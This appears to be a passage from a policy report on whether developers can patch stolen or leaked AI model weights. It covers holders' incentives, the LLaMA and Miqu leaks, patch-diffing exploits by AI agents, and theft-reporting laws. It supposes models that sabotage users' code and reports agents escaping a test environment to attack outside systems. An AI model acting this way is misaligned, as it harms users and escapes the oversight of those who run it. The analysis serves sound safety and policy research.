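A single fix that works on many retrained copies without adaptation would be more useful when the holders are unknown. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested such a fix on retrained models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Organisations often reuse these models without knowing how they were trained, and retraining for an ordinary task can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour.

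The researchers started with the model that its developer had trained to be safe. They compared its internal signals on different kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones, and used the contrast to estimate a "safety direction", which they turned into a rank-1 weight update that strengthens safe behaviour. They made the update once for each original model and added it unchanged to its retrained versions. Operators can also remove the update.

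Retraining had affected the copies' safety very differently. Of eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B, one scored 14 points lower than the version its developer had trained to be safe, and another scored 6 points higher. On average, the eight had lost 4.9 points. The patch raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than making up for that loss.

The patch did less well overall. The models had lost an average of 4.2 points across safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless questions and general ability, and the patch recovered 2.3 of those points, about 55%. Most of the remaining gap was in general ability, which had fallen by 9.5 points and barely changed with the patch. The safety score matters more to a developer that only wants to repair a safety fault.

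In models derived from Qwen3-1.7B, the patch raised safety above the original model's level, but with a sharper trade-off against general ability and answering harmless questions. It recovered about 36% of the overall loss. These side effects matter even when safety improves, because an operator might remove a patch that makes the model refuse ordinary requests.

This is the most direct evidence that a developer could repair copies it has never seen. But most of it comes from models with 1 to 2 billion weights, while a thief would presumably want a much larger one. Han and Takahashi also strengthened safety in general, whereas a developer might need to correct one specific fault. Even if a patch fits perfectly, anyone with the weights can remove the model's safety behaviour by retraining it.

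### How often people replace an old model

Nobody appears to have measured how many people install safety fixes for models they run themselves. Some evidence on how people maintain openly published models and the software around them suggests that old versions stay in use for a long time.

For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet almost daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own computers. They found 152,137 addresses where anyone could reach an Ollama server. They could tell from the version number each server returned whether it was older than the version that fixed a known security flaw.

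For five such flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with an older version had upgraded by the end of the study. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and nearly all the rest still had the flawed version. Some operators may have upgraded and moved to a new address, which the researchers would have counted as a disappearance. The fixes were for the program, not for the models it ran. Still, very few of the operators who stayed at the same address installed them, though they could get them openly and had no reason to hide.

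The share of servers with a flawed version still fell for some flaws. For one that let attackers bypass authentication, the share dropped from 61% to 41% in two months. This happened mainly because new servers came online with newer versions while old ones went offline. Stolen models would not benefit from this turnover, because someone who gets a copy from an earlier holder gets the old weights unless that holder has updated them.

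The models on these servers changed faster than the program did, but older models remained. Llama 3 and a model from Mistral, a French developer, were each present on at least one server on 360 of the 362 days with data. Llama 3 was nearly as common as its successors, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. Individual operators may not have kept the same model all year, because different servers could have had it on different days.

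Software developers also tend to keep old models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 323 open-source projects that use published models. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 transitions from one release to the next, or about 14%, and changed ordinary software libraries three times as often. When developers changed models, they usually added a new one and kept the old one, most often because they wanted a new function. A project that treated a corrected model the same way could end up running both the corrected and the faulty version.

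Public warnings do not remove faulty models from use either. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched the code of open-source projects for 16,977 models that a public database had flagged as unsafe, for reasons such as files that can run malicious code when opened. They found 3,757 of them (22%) in at least one project. People had also retrained flagged models to make 419 new ones, some of which may have inherited the flaw. One flagged sentiment classifier had 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects.

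These flaws are in the files, not in the models' behaviour, and a mention in old code does not prove that anybody still runs the model. The 22% is a share of models, not of users who ignored a warning. But in the recurring code patterns they analysed, Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that developers checked where a model came from. Developers who do not check would probably also miss a notice about a stolen model.

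Enthusiasts may be more willing to switch. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models themselves. Its members put much of their effort into tools that work with many models, because individual releases soon become obsolete, and these tools make it easy to try a new model. But people who have retrained a model usually have to repeat the training on the new version. Until research on transferring differences solves this problem, they have a reason to stay with the old model.

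### What Meta and Mistral did after leaks

Developers have had to respond to leaked weights at least twice. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers and to people in government and civil society who applied for access. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the complete set of models on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent users download files from one another's computers, so Meta could not stop the copying by shutting down one website.

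Meta tried to have public copies of LLaMA removed. It sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice dated 20 March. GitHub (2023) applied the notice to a whole network of 403 repositories because Meta had alleged that all or most of them infringed its rights in the same way. *Legal issue(s)*, a staff notice by osanseviero, reports a similar request from Meta about a copy on Hugging Face. These requests could make LLaMA harder to find but could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

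Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). The company defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and said that some people had tried to get around the approval process. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to complain that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

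Mistral reacted more calmly to a leak in early 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared online and users speculated about where it came from. In VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company identify its own model, but neither feature let Mistral change the copies.

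There is no sign that Mistral tried to persuade people to stop using the leaked model, Miqu. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, commenters praised the company's handling of the leak, and one bet that it would release an uncompressed version of one of its models within a week. Users had a reason to keep Miqu, too. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early tests Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly available model.

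Neither Meta nor Mistral appears to have issued a safety fix for the leaked copies. That is weak evidence about what a developer would do in an emergency, because neither company had announced a dangerous fault. Meta treated the leak as a copyright problem, and Mistral said its model was old.

If Mistral had needed to repair Miqu, a difference file made for Mistral's original weights might not have worked, because the public had only the compressed version. But most people had presumably downloaded that version, so Mistral could have made and tested a patch for it. A developer whose model is stolen but not released publicly may not know whether the thief has compressed or retrained the copy, and would then have to make the patch without testing it on the version in use.

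## Who would install a fix for a stolen model, and what publishing it would reveal

Even a small, well-fitting safety fix is useless unless somebody installs it. Whether the holder of a stolen model would install it depends on who they are and what the fix does. Some fixes improve the model for its holder, while others remove something they may want.

### Fixes that holders want and fixes they do not

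Suppose a mistake in training has made a model tend to sabotage its users' work, for example by inserting errors into the code it writes for certain projects. Almost anyone running the model would want to remove this tendency. The fix resembles a Windows security patch because it protects the holder and leaves the product otherwise unchanged.

Now suppose the fault is that the model helps plan cyberattacks when it should refuse. A holder who stole the model to plan cyberattacks would lose a useful feature by installing the fix, and a holder with no such plans would gain little. Windows patches, by contrast, close holes that outsiders could use against the computer's owner, but don't stop the owner from using the computer to commit crimes.

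Some holders of a stolen model would welcome a fix that others would reject. For example, a company that sells access to the model may prefer it to refuse dangerous requests, because a customer's crime could lead the police to the company.

The developer would most like holders to install an update that adds refusals, which would make the stolen model less dangerous, but holders have the best reason to install a fix for sabotage, which would make the model more useful to whoever stole it. The developer could put both changes in one file, as Microsoft does with each month's Windows changes. However, a capable holder could install the file and then retrain the model to remove the refusals, and the bundling would give every holder a reason to distrust the next file.

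Holders of a stolen model, like everyone else, want some faults fixed. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) recount in *SoK*, a review of what AI can do in software security, that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment in July 2026 and attacked several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Most holders would not want a stolen model to do this unprompted, if only because the attacks could expose them.

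### Thefts that the developer has not noticed

Microsoft can patch pirated copies of Windows without knowing about any particular act of piracy, because the patch it makes for customers also works on pirated copies. The FDA could warn people about the stolen Levemir only because someone had noticed the truck was missing and worked out which lots were on it.

A developer that runs its model only on its own servers is in the FDA's position. None of its customers has a copy, so it has no ordinary reason to publish a weight update. It would publish one only if it believed somebody else had the weights, so it must first discover the theft. Stolen weights are harder to notice than stolen medicine, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The developer may also need to find out which version the thief took, since a difference file may not work on another version.

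A developer that issues fixes only after thefts it knows about can't protect copies taken in thefts it doesn't detect. If it detects half of all thefts, and each theft produces one copy, its fixes can protect at most half of the stolen copies, even if every holder who could use a fix installs it.

A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download is in a position closer to Microsoft's. Its fix for lawful users also works for people who broke the licence, and publishing it reveals nothing about a theft. Models that a developer supplies to a few customers under contract fall in between. Mistral's leaked model, Miqu, came from such a customer. If Mistral had sent those customers a fix, somebody would have had to leak it too before people with the leaked copy could get it.

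The developer of a hosted model could imitate Microsoft by publishing a difference file for every serious safety fault, whether or not it suspected a theft. Holders of undetected copies could then install the fixes, and nobody could tell which thefts the developer knew about. But rivals would learn what faults its models had. They would also learn something about the models' design, because the dimensions of a low-rank update reveal the dimensions of the matrices it changes. A company seems very unlikely to reveal all this to help fix stolen copies that may not exist.

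Holders also need a way to recognise an affected copy. The nearest equivalent of a lot number is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. The developer could publish the hash of each affected version, and anyone with an unaltered copy could check for a match. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the check would fail on compressed or retrained copies.

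Publishing a stolen model's hash could also help the thief sell the model, because the hash lets a buyer confirm that the file is genuine. Publishing lot numbers, by contrast, makes stolen medicine harder to sell.

### The state service or company that stole the model

An intelligence service or rival company that stole the weights knows what it took, has probably kept an unaltered copy, and can follow everything the developer publishes. But it has reason to distrust a fix, because the developer would probably like the stolen copy to fail and the fix might be an attack. A difference file contains only numbers, so it can't reveal the thief's location, but it could make the model slightly worse at everything or add a fault that few inputs trigger. The thief could test the corrected model, but tests can easily miss a fault that rare.

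A skilled thief may not need the file to fix the model. If the developer announces that its model sabotages certain kinds of code, the thief's engineers can look for this behaviour and train the model to stop. Withholding the file may therefore make little difference if the developer describes the fault in detail.

### The buyer who knows

A criminal group or small company that knowingly buys a stolen model depends on what the seller tells it. The seller may have compressed or retrained the model, or lied about which model it is. The seller has little reason to pass on bad news about the model, though the buyer might see a public announcement.

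This buyer needs a ready-made fix more than an intelligence service does, because it is less likely to have engineers who can make one. But it may be afraid to download the file, since websites can record their visitors' internet addresses. Users of pirated Windows had a similar worry about contact with Microsoft. A third party could pass the file on, as Qihoo 360 did with repairs for WannaCry. The developer could also add a digital signature so the buyer could confirm that nobody had altered the file on the way. But a signature proves only that the file came from the developer, whom the buyer may distrust.

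Many operators with nothing to hide don't install fixes, as Xu and colleagues found with Ollama servers. People who knowingly buy stolen models would probably be no more likely to install them, unless the fault was causing them obvious trouble.

### People who do not know which model they are using

Customers of a service that secretly runs a stolen model may have the most to gain from a fix for sabotage, because the model is spoiling their work. They also have no particular reason to distrust the developer. But they cannot install the fix themselves, and they see only a website and whatever name the operator has given the model, so they could read a warning without realising it concerned them.

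A warning would be more useful if it included a test that customers could run, such as a few questions that the stolen model answers unusually. Once the test was public, the operator could block those questions or retrain the model to answer them differently. Customers who ran the test might also mistake a different model, trained on the stolen model's answers, for the stolen one.

Only the operator can install the fix, and the operator may have been deceived too. A firm might have paid a supplier for what looked like a licensed copy, or downloaded a renamed model from a sharing website. Such a firm would resemble the British firms with counterfeit Windows. It has the weights, wants them to work properly and has less to fear from contacting the developer, although it might have to stop using the model. It is probably the holder most likely to install a fix, but nobody knows how many such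 firms there would be, and there might be none if the thief had kept the model secret.

The following table summarises the likely position of each holder.

| Holder | Can recognise the copy | Would hear of the fix | Would trust the file | Would want a fix for sabotage | Would want refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State service or company that stole the model | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes, but might make its own | Rarely |
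| Buyer who knows | If the seller was honest | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes | Rarely |
| Deceived operator | If the copy is unaltered | Perhaps | Probably | Yes | Often |
| Customer of a service | Rarely | Perhaps | Yes, but cannot install it | Yes | Varies |

The number of copies is a poor guide to how many people a fix would protect, because one operator can serve many customers. If ten operators run a stolen model and one of them has 90% of the customers, persuading that operator to install the fix protects more people than persuading the other nine.

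### Hosting companies in the pharmacist's role

Companies that rent out computers for running AI models could check for stolen copies, much as European pharmacists scan medicines. A developer could give them a confidential list of the stolen files' hashes, and they could search their machines for matches. A deceived operator would then learn that the model was stolen without the developer announcing the theft publicly.

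Having hosting companies check customers' files against the stolen model's hash would probably catch fewer copies than pharmacy scanning catches packages. A state service can run the model in its own data centre. A thief who rents computers can encrypt the files, or change a few weights so that the hash no longer matches. Checking whether a sample of the weights is close to the original values might catch a compressed copy, but the developer would have to share some of its secret weights with the hosting company. The company's other customers might also object to having their files inspected.

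Websites where people share models are in a better position, because they can examine the files users publish. GitHub's response to Meta's complaint about LLaMA shows that an intermediary can act on a large scale at a developer's request. A sharing site could also keep a warning on a removed model's page, so that people who had already downloaded it might learn about the fault.

A pharmacist who finds a stolen package refuses to supply it. A hosting company would probably likewise shut down a service that runs on a stolen model, since it could face legal trouble for knowingly running one, even if the model had been repaired. The shutdown protects the service's customers from the fault, but the operator can move to a less careful host.

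### What software patches reveal to attackers

Publishing a patch also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack computers that don't have the patch yet.

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, a 2008 paper by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, showed that a computer could do part of this work. Using patches from Windows Update for five Microsoft programs, they automatically produced inputs that triggered the flaws, usually within minutes and in one case in under 30 seconds. At the time, about 24 hours passed before 80% of computers had checked Windows Update for a new patch. Brumley and colleagues warned that the first people to receive a patch might be able to attack most of the remaining computers before those computers were patched.

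Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the paper overstated because a working attack takes many steps, and the researchers had automated only one of them, and only in certain cases. Their definition of an exploit was broad enough to include an input that only crashes a program.

AI agents can now complete more of these steps. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents with their safeguards switched off. The agents were given the old and patched versions of real programs, but not the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 did best, triggering the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and breaking into a test server in 20. The figures were 85 and 6 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and 64 and 0 for Kimi Code with Kimi K3.

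Having the patched program seemed to help Codex break in. On a subset of 20 tasks, it succeeded on five with the patched program and two without it. With so few tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain. When Wijayadi and colleagues turned on the standard protections that make programs harder to attack, Codex repeated only 2 of its 20 earlier successes.

Attackers outside the laboratory also respond to published information. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch both increase attacks in the short run. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that in a study of 18 flaws that attackers were already using in secret, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. It also reports a study of 75,807 flaws, of which only about 4% had public attack code. For those flaws, the median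 time until somebody published the code was two days, though the mean was 91 days.

A patch can also reveal a flaw before any announcement. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with fixes on GitHub and found that, for 97.1% of them, developers had added the fix to the code before the flaw became public. The median gap was 18 days.

AI does not yet seem to have shortened the time between the disclosure of a flaw and real attacks on it. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Their review is a preprint, and the agents tested in *CyberBinGym* are too recent for public records to show much of their effect.

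### What a fix for a model would reveal

A developer can protect its customers by correcting the copy on its own servers before it publishes anything, which leaves only the stolen copies uncorrected. This largely avoids the problem that Brumley and colleagues described, in which attackers have already studied a patch that paying customers are still waiting for. The problem returns if the developer has other models with the same fault that it has not yet corrected.

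A thief could learn about the fault by applying the difference file to a spare copy and comparing the two versions' answers to the same requests. This requires the original weights, so a difference file alone reveals much less to the public than a Windows patch does. A written description may reveal more, because if it explains which requests get past the model's refusals, anyone with access to an uncorrected copy can use them.

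Revealing that a model fails to refuse harmful requests is especially risky. When Microsoft reveals a flaw in Windows, the danger is that somebody will attack the holder. But if a developer reveals that its stolen model will help with cyberattacks, the holder, who might not have known this, could ignore the fix and use the ability. Publishing such a fix could therefore do more harm than good.

The fix may also improve the thief's model, and the easiest way to make one would improve it the most. If the developer subtracts the stolen version's weights from those of its newest version, the resulting difference file contains every improvement made in between. To avoid giving these away, the developer would have to start from the stolen version and train only the safety fix. Even then, the thief would get a more reliable model if the fault had interfered with the thief's use of the model.

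Publishing a fix would confirm that a model was stolen and identify which one, which potential buyers, rivals and other governments may not know. If the developer had never announced the model, the fix would also reveal that it exists. It would also warn the thief that the developer had discovered the theft, which could give the thief time to destroy evidence. These risks are much smaller once a leak is public, as LLaMA's was within about a week.

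### Reporting duties after a theft

A developer that keeps a theft from the public may still have to report it to the authorities. California and New York have passed laws on this, and the EU has a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thefts of weights count | Those that cause death or bodily injury | Those that cause death or bodily injury | Any, with no injury required |
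| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that it happened | 5 days after the developer becomes aware of it |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, but only if the incident already meets that definition. A developer could therefore discover that its most dangerous model has been stolen and have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until someone is injured or killed.

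New York originally planned to require more. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that would have covered a theft of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopted the same injury condition as California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

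The EU's rules are broader. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act states that developers of models with systemic risk should report serious incidents to the European Commission and national authorities without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to report any serious cybersecurity breach that they know or reasonably suspect involved their model. This includes exfiltration of the model's weights, meaning unauthorised access to them or their transfer out of secure storage. The company must update its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

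None of these reporting rules requires anyone to tell the public or the holders of a stolen model. California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Confidentiality can protect an investigation, but the rules do not make any agency responsible for warning the public when a company's own response is inadequate, as the FDA is for medicines. The EU code comes closest, because it requires a company to report what it is doing about the theft and what it recommends that the authorities do, which could include a public warning.

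### The case for publishing and the case against

The best argument for publishing is that the fault may harm people who had no part in the theft. A hospital's software supplier might have secretly used a stolen model to write code, or a runaway agent built on the model might attack a company's systems. The developer may be the only one who knows about the fault. Withholding the fix could also hurt the wrong people, because a skilled thief may find and repair the fault anyway, while an operator who was deceived about the model's origin probably cannot. The developer has already paid to investigate the fault for its own customers, although it would still have to make and test a version of the fix for the stolen weights.

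The best argument against providing fixes for a stolen model is that there may be no innocent people to help. If an intelligence service steals a model and keeps it for its own use, there are no customers or deceived operators. The thief might be the only one to benefit, and could use the improved model to harm others. Providing fixes also makes theft slightly more attractive, though a state that wants a model badly enough to steal it would probably steal it even if it expected no fixes.

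Whether publishing a fix prevents more harm than it causes depends partly on how far the stolen model has spread. Suppose a fault in stolen copies does $100 million of damage to outsiders a year, and fixing it would allow the thief to do an extra $20 million. If the operators who install the fix account for 10% of the harm to outsiders, publishing it prevents $10 million of damage and causes $20 million. If the model has spread to many deceived operators and those who install the fix account for 40% of the harm, publishing it prevents $40 million of damage and still causes $20 million. These numbers are invented, and a developer would struggle to estimate the real ones.

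Publishing a fix is therefore easiest to justify after a public leak, when it would confirm little that isn't already known, and when the fault harms outsiders without helping whoever has the model. It is hardest to justify when one hostile state has the model and the fault mainly hinders that state's plans.

If the theft is still secret, the developer could ask a government to warn a particular holder privately. The developer could also publish a warning without the fix, telling people to stop using the stolen model, much as the FDA told patients to stop using the stolen insulin. Holders might not believe the warning, because the developer has an obvious reason to exaggerate the stolen copy's faults.
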